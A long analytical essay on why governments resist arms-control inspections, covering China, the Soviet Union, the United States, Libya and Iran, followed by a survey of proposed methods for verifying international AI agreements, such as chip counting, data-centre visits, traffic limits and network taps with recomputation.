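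Chinese and American officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but the Chinese foreign ministry suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The inequality does not explain the suspension. Nobody had proposed inspections, so the government was using the talks to put pressure on Washington over Taiwan, not protecting a secret. After the suspension, China still made voluntary declarations of the kind it favours. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and that November Xi and President Biden stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

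### The origins of COVID-19

The inquiry into how the COVID-19 pandemic began is a useful test of Chinese attitudes, because much of what the investigators wanted had no obvious military value. However, the inquiry was not arms control, and the World Health Organization (WHO) cannot inspect a country without its consent.

In January and February 2021, China let foreign experts work with Chinese colleagues in Wuhan, where doctors had found the first known cases of COVID-19. The visitors spent about half of their four weeks in quarantine. They then visited hospitals, the Huanan food market and, for a few hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. In their joint report, published in March, the two teams judged it "extremely unlikely" that the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

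On the day of publication, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said the team had found it hard to get raw data, Fortune (2021) reported. He also said the laboratory theory needed more investigation. The Chinese government welcomed the report as vindication, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese experts, replied that both sides had analysed the same data together in Wuhan, but that Chinese law prevented the visitors from copying or removing some of it.

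In July 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, proposed a second phase of the inquiry into the origins of covid-19 that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's health commission, rejected the plan, saying it showed arrogance towards science. WHO then set up a panel of 27 experts, which reported in June 2025. According to WHO (2025), China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

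The panel thought the available evidence pointed to an animal source but could not rule out a laboratory leak. Twenty-three of the panel's original members wrote in *COVID's origins*, an article in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin.

China's National Health Commission rejected part of the WHO panel's report on the origins of COVID-19. It said the panel had found no new evidence, and it blamed manipulation by "certain countries and individuals" (CGTN, *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins*, 2025). Two months earlier, the government had published its own white paper on the pandemic. In *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025), the commission described China's conduct as open and transparent and called for an investigation in the United States.

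The complaint about politics had some basis. Twelve days before that white paper appeared, the White House had published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. In 2021 Trump, then out of office, had demanded that China pay 10 trillion dollars in compensation. A government that expects others to use its records as evidence for such a claim has reason to withhold them, even if it believes they would clear it.

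What China withheld suggests a broader motive than hiding a laboratory accident. Records from the markets might strengthen the case for an animal source, so a government concerned only about the laboratory should have wanted to release them. Withholding both market and laboratory records makes more sense if officials wanted to avoid any finding that the pandemic began in Wuhan through a Chinese failure. Some of the evidence may also no longer exist, since the authorities closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020.

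Chinese leaders also had reason to worry about opinion at home. In February 2020 many citizens were furious when Li Wenliang died, a Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the disease. An independent account of those weeks would have shown what officials knew and whom they silenced. No record like the Politburo notes or Saddam's tapes exists to confirm that fear of public anger drove the decision, but that fear explains the refusals better than military secrecy does. Secrecy might explain withholding laboratory files, which could contain something useful to a foreign army, but it would not explain withholding a list of animals on market stalls.

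### Military weakness or Party rule

Wu Riqiang, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, believes that China's nuclear secrecy comes from its weakness. In an article that Rust summarises, Wu argues that Chinese leaders have long seen arms control as a trick to keep them inferior, so they have valued secrecy and the survival of their weapons above reassuring other countries. Wu expects that as the arsenal grows, they will become more confident that it would survive an attack, and more willing to reassure other countries. Zhang made much the same prediction about mobile missiles two decades earlier.

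Critics doubt that weakness is the real reason for China's secrecy. In the 1990s the American military gave Chinese officers detailed briefings and tours, and thought it received too little in return. The Chinese replied that a much weaker country could not safely reveal as much. Gallagher quotes American experts who accepted that such reasons were partly true but thought they masked "a fundamental reluctance to open up the Chinese military establishment". A bigger arsenal will not remove that reluctance if it comes from the Communist Party's need to control information.

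China's record with inspectors counts against the simplest version of this criticism. The Party has ruled throughout, yet since the 1980s China has gone from accepting no international inspections to receiving hundreds. Party rule may still influence which inspections China accepts. Inspectors at a chemical factory check declared equipment against an agreed list, and if they find a fault, a manager is likely to take the blame. The COVID-19 investigators, by contrast, asked an open question whose answer might have implicated the leadership.

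Wu's explanation, by contrast, fits COVID-19 poorly, because military inferiority was irrelevant there. It fits nuclear weapons better, and the recent build-up partly tests it. The Arms Control Association cites American estimates that China has about 600 operational warheads and will have roughly 1,000 by 2030. At its September 2025 parade, China displayed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. It now has the mobile missiles that Zhang thought would make numbers less sensitive, but neither the white paper nor the April 2026 report gives a total.

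Secrecy about its nuclear arsenal protects China less than it used to. In 2021 independent researchers found large fields of new missile silos on commercial satellite images, and the Pentagon publishes an estimate of China's warhead count. An official total would still remove some uncertainty, and satellites can't show how many silos contain missiles. But if China kept its numbers secret only because it feared a disarming strike, it should have become a little more open about them by now.

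A defender of Wu's view can answer that it is too early to tell. China is still far behind the United States and Russia, and Trump's planned Golden Dome, a much larger American missile defence, may make even 600 warheads seem too few. Rust sees a hint in the white paper that Beijing might accept more voluntary measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He also warns against treating openness as a good sign in itself, because a government that began to advertise its nuclear strength might be giving up its defensive policy. The parade partly fits that warning, since it displayed the weapons most likely to impress foreigners without giving them a way to verify anything.

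China's nuclear build-up has exposed a weakness in relying on declared intentions. China promises to keep its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", and it has used much the same language while its arsenal has grown rapidly. The promise contains no number, so counting warheads could not show that China had broken it.

Domestic reasons for secrecy may have become stronger as the force has grown. In July 2023 Xi replaced the two leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and corruption cases against senior officers followed. Inspectors might find equipment that did not work, which would expose a weakness to an enemy and embarrass the Party at home. A larger force would make that discovery less dangerous militarily but no less embarrassing.

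The Soviet Union kept refusing inspectors for more than a decade after its main military reasons for doing so had faded. Even if Chinese secrecy began because China was weak, it may likewise outlast that weakness. Wu predicts only that a more confident China will take steps that reduce the risk of war, such as reassuring other countries about its forces, and a government can do that without admitting inspectors.

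## Whether authoritarian rule explains the resistance

The Soviet, Iraqi and Chinese governments controlled information at home and faced no free elections, and all three turned inspectors away from places they cared about. On a strong reading, they resisted because they were authoritarian and would largely have stopped if they had become democracies. On a weaker reading, they had the same fears as every government, and authoritarian rule only added a fear of losing control of information at home. The strong reading makes different predictions from the other explanations.

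| Explanation | Who should resist inspection | What should reduce the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian rule | Closed governments, whatever the weapon and whoever inspects | Democracy, or looser control of information |
| Military weakness | Any government whose forces might not survive an attack | A larger or better hidden force |
| Rivalry | Any government asked to admit an enemy | Better relations, or neutral inspectors |
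| The technology | Any government that keeps permitted secrets beside the banned item | A check that reveals less |

Soviet and Russian history does not fit the strong reading well. Moscow accepted inspectors in 1986 and 1987, before the Soviet Union held its first contested national elections in March 1989. Russia was much freer under Yeltsin, yet the army still kept its biological laboratories closed to inspectors.

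Nuclear inspections allow a wider comparison of authoritarian and democratic states. As NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains, ordinary inspections covered only declared sites and materials, so Iraq and North Korea could hide weapons work from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol to close that gap. Cuba and Vietnam, both one-party states, brought it into force. Brazil, a democracy, declined to sign, and in 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design from inspectors. Cuba and Vietnam gave up little by accepting the protocol because they had no enrichment plants to protect.

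Authoritarian governments appear more often among those caught hiding nuclear activities. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) names Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria as states that had failed to declare all their nuclear activities. Only South Korea was a democracy by then, and its undeclared experiments included one in 1982, under military rule, and others in 2000, under an elected government. Most of the five states were also in the Middle East and had dangerous neighbours, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those conditions from the effect of regime type.

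### American limits on inspection

In March 1987 the United States proposed that inspectors under the INF Treaty could go anywhere at any time. Soviet negotiators accepted the principle, and American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors demanding entry to intelligence sites, weapons laboratories and defence contractors' factories. By late August the United States had dropped the idea and was proposing inspections at listed sites.

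The Americans had another reason to accept narrower inspections, besides protecting their secrets. Under earlier plans each side would have kept 100 warheads on such missiles, but in July Gorbachev agreed to scrap the missiles altogether. After that, a single missile found anywhere would prove a violation, so inspectors had less to establish. Because both reasons favoured narrower inspections, it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the worry about secrets also came up in planning for a treaty on long-range weapons, which neither side meant to ban completely. In February 1988 Shultz told a closed meeting that the government would have to balance the inspections it wanted against their effect on "our own security", according to minutes quoted in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

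The United States has written its resistance to chemical inspections into law. In 1998 Congress passed an act to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate had approved in April 1997. The act lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, and requires officials to get a search warrant if the owner of a site will not consent. The president's right to refuse protects military secrets, and the rule on samples mainly protects companies' formulas. The warrant requirement protects owners from unreasonable searches, so that part of the resistance comes from limits on government power that an authoritarian state lacks.

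In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the ban on biological weapons. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, received visits at those sites, and faced investigation if others suspected a breach. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not catch cheaters. The last objection has some merit, since the Soviet Union had long used vaccine production as cover for its weapons programme.

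Two months later, journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small germ-production plant from commercial parts. The agencies considered this defensive research, which the ban permits, but some arms control specialists thought the bomblet violated the ban. Inspections might have raised that dispute earlier. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, so it was not simply waiting for less intrusive inspections.

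Some American opposition is to arms control itself. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted down the nuclear test ban treaty. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, says the vote was widely considered the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. Many senators complained that small tests could go undetected under the treaty, so they were asking for more verification. *Brakeman or booster?*, which compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate was one of the factors behind the decline of American arms control after the Cold War. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine any new agreement that a significant faction in Congress would not oppose.

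An authoritarian leader who wants a treaty may find it easier to get one than a democratic leader would. Gorbachev had to overcome opposition from the KGB and the General Staff, but he could replace a defence minister who objected, and he did not need a two-thirds vote in an elected senate.

Although the American cases are enough to reject the strong reading, they don't rule out the weaker one, because none of them shows an American government refusing inspectors mainly to keep information from its own citizens. By contrast, Egel and Vaynman write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that Soviet leaders in the early Cold War feared transparency partly because it might make people at home doubt the system's authority.

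### What the statistics measure

Researchers have not isolated the effect of regime type on whether governments accept inspection. Most of the closely related studies count treaty ratifications. Karlas's *Multilateral arms control* followed 205 states and eight treaties from 1963 to 2018 and found that democracies were more likely to ratify, although external threats and possession of the weapons concerned changed this pattern. Brender's *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification* (2018) studied 186 countries between 1975 and 2010. Its results supported the idea that democracies ratify more, and suggested that states favour treaties that are easy to comply with. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* makes a similar argument about weapons such as landmines, and adds that states in insecure surroundings ratify later.

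A government can ratify many treaties without admitting inspectors. Uppsala University (2026) calculates that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. The landmine ban, which most democracies have joined, relies on states to report on themselves.

Studies of political support for arms control have the same drawback. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, Tobias Risse found that democracies back limits on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but back nuclear limits only when democracies lead the effort. The centre's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* describes a second study, which found that weaker states with a major power as a rival were less supportive. Both results suggest that governments' support depends partly on which other states are involved, as the rivalry explanation predicts.

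*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) studies inspection directly, covering 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, the parties inspected each other. In agreements among three or more states, an international or outside body inspected nearly half the time. International bodies also handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for checking a suspected violation. The number of parties was the best predictor of who inspected, but the team did not report on regime type.

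The closest thing to a test of this explanation is a 2002 protocol to the UN convention against torture, which lets international experts visit places of detention, where a repressive government has much to hide. By January 2018 the protocol had 87 parties. Chang (2018), in *Another Empty Promise?*, found that violating human rights did not deter governments from joining, and that most members gave the visitors unhindered access. States with a common-law system, in which courts can give treaties more force, were less likely to join. The United States has ratified the convention but not the protocol.

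However, the experts' reports stay confidential unless the government asks for them to be published, and about half the members had not asked. Repressive governments may therefore tolerate visitors if they can control who reads the findings. The evidence is indirect, because some elected governments also torture prisoners, and the most closed states, including China, have not joined.

A better study would record every request for access and compare governments that faced similar threats and had similar weapons. Even that would miss requests that nobody made because they expected a refusal. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid writes that the related question of whether autocracies break international rules more often has not yet been systematically investigated, and sets out a survey experiment with 2,000 senior officials in ten countries.

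### Political upheaval as an opening

Changes within a regime might determine whether a government will accept inspection, even if regime type doesn't. Vaynman argues that adversaries are more likely to sign arms control agreements when one of them is going through domestic political volatility, such as a change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest. Volatility makes other governments less sure of their earlier judgement of that state. This uncertainty is enough to make an agreement more likely, even if they don't believe a reformer has taken over.

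The next step depends on the governments' earlier relationship. Governments that trusted each other informally begin to hedge by writing down an agreement with light monitoring, such as information exchanges. Those that expected each other to cheat, and had no agreement, become willing to risk one if it includes intrusive inspection.

A government's demand for intrusive inspection is strongest when it has real doubts about its rival but is no longer almost sure the rival will cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal is worth 4 to a government if its rival is honest and −10 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1 but take 1 off the deal's value in either case. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of being a cheat, the deal is worth −8.6 without inspections and −1.5 with them, so the government refuses it either way. If a new leader in the rival state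 lowers the chance to 50 per cent, the deal is worth −3 without inspections but 0.5 with them, so the government accepts it only with inspections. At 10 per cent, the deal is worth 2.6 without inspections and 2.5 with them, so inspections are no longer worthwhile.

Vaynman's evidence includes a dataset of agreements between adversaries. The version used in Vaynman's 2014 doctoral dissertation covers 1816 to 2007. In that data, leadership change and unrest each made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes, and their effect on monitoring depended on the states' previous relations. The book adds case studies. The main one describes how Reagan's advisers argued on 10 September 1987 about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were studying American volatility too. In December 1986 one official analysed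 Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales.

The theory explains why Washington would risk an agreement with Moscow better than it explains why Moscow would let Americans into its missile bases. Gorbachev's belief that nobody was going to attack is a better explanation for Moscow's decision. Volatility is also far more common than arms control agreements. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, a period with many thousands of changes of leader and outbreaks of unrest. Most negotiations last long enough for at least one country to experience some volatility, so researchers writing case studies can nearly always find an example. The statistical comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, but it can only show that volatility makes an agreement more likely.

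Vaynman's argument does not require either government to be democratic. A new authoritarian ruler can create the doubt it requires, but a secure one who has held the same policy for years does not. Libya fits the argument poorly because Muammar Qaddafi had ruled for 34 years when he admitted inspectors. However, Libya was giving up weapons unilaterally rather than agreeing to mutual limits.

### Libya after 2003

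On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British experts removed the most sensitive equipment, and international inspectors checked what was left. In October, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so Qaddafi knew they had discovered at least part of the nuclear programme. He also wanted to end the country's isolation, and unlike Saddam he was rewarded for disarming. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

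In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Qaddafi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October.

Inspection had very little to do with this defeat. The uprising began inside Libya, and NATO attacked tanks, air defences and command posts, which the inspectors had not come to examine. It is harder to say whether Qaddafi would have survived by keeping the weapons programmes. NATO would probably not have bombed a country with a working nuclear weapon, but in 2003 much of Libya's nuclear equipment was still in crates, and it might not have had a bomb by 2011. Libya still had chemical weapons during the war, and they did not deter NATO. It had destroyed only about half its declared mustard agent, and the next government found and declared shells that Qaddafi had hidden from the inspectors.

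### Iran before and after the 2025 strikes

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors monitored its enrichment plants with cameras and electronic seals, and Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses that the protocol was meant to continue after the deal's other limits expired.

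Hassan Rouhani had become president in 2013, which fits Vaynman's theory. But Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had the final say before and after Rouhani's election. An earlier opening came in 2009, a few months after mass protests over a disputed election, when Iranian negotiators provisionally accepted a plan to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel. Rival politicians in Tehran attacked the plan and it collapsed. The volatility that made foreigners willing to try a deal had also made it harder for Iran's government to accept one.

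The United States left the 2015 deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Egel and Vaynman praise the deal's "snapback" clause, which let the other parties restore UN sanctions without withdrawing from the deal if Iran broke its promises. Iran had no equivalent way to punish the United States. It responded by exceeding the limits from 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

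On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in late August. In September Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections, but the sanctions returned at the end of the month, and Iran abandoned the arrangement in November. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, and they could not confirm where Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

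Iran's complaint is partly right. The agency's finding gave Israel a public justification, and years of reports had described what each plant did and how much uranium Iran held. But others had found the plants without inspectors' help. An opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, Western intelligence services had found Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, and Israeli agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Israel's killing of senior commanders and scientists on the first day of the war showed that its intelligence also reached people and places no inspector had visited. It is not publicly known whether inspection reports helped anyone choose a particular target.

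The timing also counts against blaming inspection for the attacks. Israel and the United States bombed these plants after Iran had greatly expanded enrichment and reduced inspectors' access, not between 2016 and 2018, when inspectors had the most access. One could reply that full access did not keep the United States in the deal, so it would not have guaranteed Iran's safety.

### The lessons other rulers might draw

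These cases can influence rulers even if the rulers judge them unfairly. In March 2011, days after NATO's campaign began, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade. Khamenei mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea, and its government reacted furiously.

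Yet four years after mocking Qaddafi, Khamenei allowed Iran to accept one of the most intrusive inspection systems any country had agreed to. The 2015 deal let Iran keep its centrifuges and its ability to enrich uranium, which Libya had given up. Khamenei seems to have concluded that surrendering the programme was dangerous, but that inspectors were tolerable if Iran kept the means to rebuild. The 2025 strikes weaken that conclusion, because Iran had kept its programme and was attacked anyway. A ruler could reasonably infer either that a country should never build a programme that might provoke an attack, or that it should finish a bomb quickly and in secret. Only the second lesson would give a ruler a strong new reason to keep inspectors out.

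Considering only Qaddafi and Saddam exaggerates the danger to rulers of accepting disarmament and inspections. Less dramatic cases, in which the ruler stayed in power, attract less attention. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the nuclear weapons that Kazakhstan had inherited from the Soviet Union, admitted inspectors, and remained president until 2019. Bashar al-Assad let inspectors oversee the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014 and stayed in power for another decade, though he kept part of the programme hidden.

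Gorbachev's fall is a different kind of warning. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four years after the INF Treaty was signed. Economic collapse, nationalism in the republics and the Party's loss of authority did far more to destroy it than the presence of thirty American inspectors at a Soviet factory. Inspection may have contributed indirectly, as one of several concessions that turned officers against Gorbachev. Marshal Akhromeyev supported the August 1991 coup and killed himself when it failed, though the plotters' immediate aim was to stop a different treaty, which would have given the republics more power.

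Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely. In a speech soon after he took over the Party in late 2012, Xi blamed the collapse on wavering ideology and the Soviet party's loss of control over the army. Neither has much to do with arms inspections, but both would make a ruler wary of inspectors who question officers or publish what they find. Yet China agreed to admit chemical weapons inspectors in 1997, only six years after the collapse.

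## How limits on AI autonomy could be checked and what each check reveals

A government that admits inspectors to its chemical factories may still refuse to let them into its data centres, because the two places hold different secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists, have studied how two features of a technology affect the chances of an arms control agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use or, in an AI agreement, forbidden use from permitted use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look more closely, and the more integrated the technology is, the more they see that has nothing to do with the agreement.

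Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, as these examples show.

| | Few uses | Many uses in the military or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Cyber weapons, modern drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

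Long-range missiles were among the easiest weapons to limit. For warships and aircraft, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. They accepted close inspection of nuclear material, partly because inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about an army. Where a technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish, almost every attempt at an agreement failed. The exception was the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

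The 24 technologies are weaker evidence for this pattern than they seem, because Vaynman and Volpe rated them themselves and only five fell into the worst group. One of those five was motor vehicles, and it is doubtful that many governments ever wanted to limit them.

Vaynman and Volpe's account of rockets is more persuasive because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. When talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in silos and its space rockets still used large, well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation helped make SALT I possible, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. If the separation mattered, governments can make a technology easier to check by keeping its military and civilian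 versions in different places.

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI, but they expected it to belong in the same category as cyber weapons and drones, and thought this would defeat attempts to control military AI. Daley is less pessimistic about data centres, placing them between biotechnology and missiles in fixed silos. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it needs power, cooling and parts from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes.

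Outsiders can spot a large data centre almost as easily as a missile silo, but they can't see what it is computing, just as they can't see what is growing in a fermenter. Data centres also compare badly with missiles on integration, because general-purpose chips have thousands of uses, while a missile has one. How much these problems matter depends on the rule inspectors are trying to check.

### Three rules and who holds the evidence

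Suppose two governments agree that no major military action may begin without a human decision. Evidence of compliance would be in the design of command software, the records of who approved each order, and the way officers behave in exercises. The armed forces hold nearly all of it. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it, so watching what states do would not show whether they were complying. This agreement therefore could not rely on the approach Vaynman and Volpe suggest, which is that states might do better to regulate what others do with AI than what AI they possess, since actions have visible effects. Software is also easy to change, so an inspector who found a human confirmation step would have little assurance that it was still there days later.

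*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and projects that it will remain limited even after five years of serious work. This assessment mainly concerns mobile devices such as drones, but command centres are at least as sensitive. The principle that Trump and Xi endorsed in November 2026 is therefore among the hardest to check.

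A rule against AI research without human approval would mostly affect companies. The evidence is in each agent's permissions, the computing jobs it submits, the code it changes and the record of who approved its work. AI companies hold this evidence and already log much of it. Negotiators would first have to define research, since an agent that repairs a faulty program may also be speeding up the training of the next model. A recorded approval also does not prove that anybody considered the risks. OpenAI's staff decided to let their test continue in June 2026, so an inspector looking only for a human decision would have found one.

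A ban on training above a set scale is the easiest of these rules to express in numbers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures scale in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². An Nvidia H100 can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ would take about 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on a thousand chips.

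Evidence about training is spread among chip makers, power companies, cloud providers and data centre operators, so inspectors can compare their records. But the scale of training is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so a limit that was cautious when governments signed it may become loose within a few years.

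A low limit also makes checking harder. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 15 times as many operations as the draft treaty allows in one training run. Inspectors enforcing that treaty would need to detect much smaller projects, which probably means examining more sites in more detail. Research by AI agents can use even less computing power than those projects.

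### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors of data centres must confirm that declared machines did what their owner says they did and that nobody is using undeclared machines. A government that meant to cheat would exploit whichever check was weaker.

The search for undeclared machines starts with counting chips. Manufacturers hand over their production and sales records, and governments declare where the chips are. Inspectors then compare the totals, visit data centres to count the chips there, and install cameras to make sure none leave. Satellite images, heat readings and electricity use can help find undeclared sites.

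Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but that most of the other methods they studied needed years of research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of their study recommends tracking chips more than buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make the relevant generations of chips in 2023.

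Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to account for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them, with help from whistleblowers. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated. If more countries learn to make advanced chips, a late agreement will mean more factories to watch and more old chips to find.

Physical inspection needs no new technology either, and Ansari rates it as ready to use. Inspectors can examine chips for tampering, trace cables and check seals, but they cannot see what the chips are computing or be everywhere all the time. Rules for their visits would also become outdated quickly. Uppsala University proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, but observes that chemical inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. It also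 warns against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff employment, which drives away experienced people.

A chip count reveals less than a visit, but it still shows how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis. A government that was behind would have much the same reason to hide that total as China had to hide the size of its small missile force. Visits also reveal details of buildings, power supplies and cooling, which could help an enemy choose what to bomb or sabotage. Managed access could keep inspectors away from other customers' machines, but inspectors would then need another way to establish that those machines were not being used to break the rules.

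### Identifying work from outside the machines

Training and ordinary use leave different traces in power consumption and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using data from a computing centre that was not trying to deceive anyone. Even that accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose one job in a hundred is forbidden training and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones. About five in six alarms would be false, and inspectors could check each one only by asking to see more.

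Better sensors may reduce the errors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, ordinary AI use and other work. The measurements include training hidden within work declared as serving users, a more realistic test than one in which the operator cooperates.

Another approach is to restrict the network so that large-scale training becomes impractical. Machines training a model together must keep exchanging corrections, but copies of the finished model can answer users without exchanging data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this difference on two connected computers with two chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the computers, about 100,000 times the average of roughly 10 kilobytes a second for answering text requests.

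Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would separate training a model from using one in their test. Generating images came close to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model before use exceeded it, so a real agreement would need an exception for loading. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the basic mechanism still worked against it. The test used only four chips, too few to show that the limit would work in a data centre with 100,000, and training methods that communicate less are still improving.

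A traffic limit exposes very little, because the inspector learns only how much data moved. But it does not help check the rule on AI research. An agent that designs experiments is using a finished model, so its traffic resembles that of any other agent or chatbot. Someone has to examine the content of that traffic to find out what the agent is working on.

### Network taps and recomputation

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, proposes a way to examine the content without letting the foreign verifier read it. The system would work as follows:

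1. Glass splitters copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
2. A simple device called a network tap turns the copied data into hashes, short codes that serve as fingerprints. The verifier receives the hashes, from which it cannot recover the data.
3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a description of the work it belongs to.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into an isolated computing room on its own site.
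5. Computers belonging to each side check that the data match the hashes. They then run the work again to see whether it gives the same result, and test whether it complied with the rules.
6. If the two sides' computers agree, the room releases a verdict and nothing else.

Random sampling takes much less work than examining everything. Suppose that one piece of work in a thousand breaks the rules and that running it again always exposes the violation. A verifier that checks 3,000 pieces at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, even if the data centre handled many millions. However, sampling can find only what passed through the network tap, so people still have to guard the building and inspect the cables.

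A mismatch does not prove cheating, since a faulty chip or a software error could also cause one. Cankaya cites the mistaken judgement that Iraq still had banned weapons as a warning against treating ambiguous technical signs as proof. The two governments would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches, and each step of an investigation would probably expose more of the operator's data.

Parts of this system existed by the summer of 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical taps that two engineering firms, Ulyssean and Amodo, have prototyped. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot, still under construction, that combines taps and recomputation on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is preparing a tougher trial on working machines at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial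 testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. Lucid and the institute settled the rules for publishing results before testing began, so Lucid can't easily hide a failure.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device and estimates that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. However, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether manufacturers could supply enough taps that can handle a data centre's traffic.

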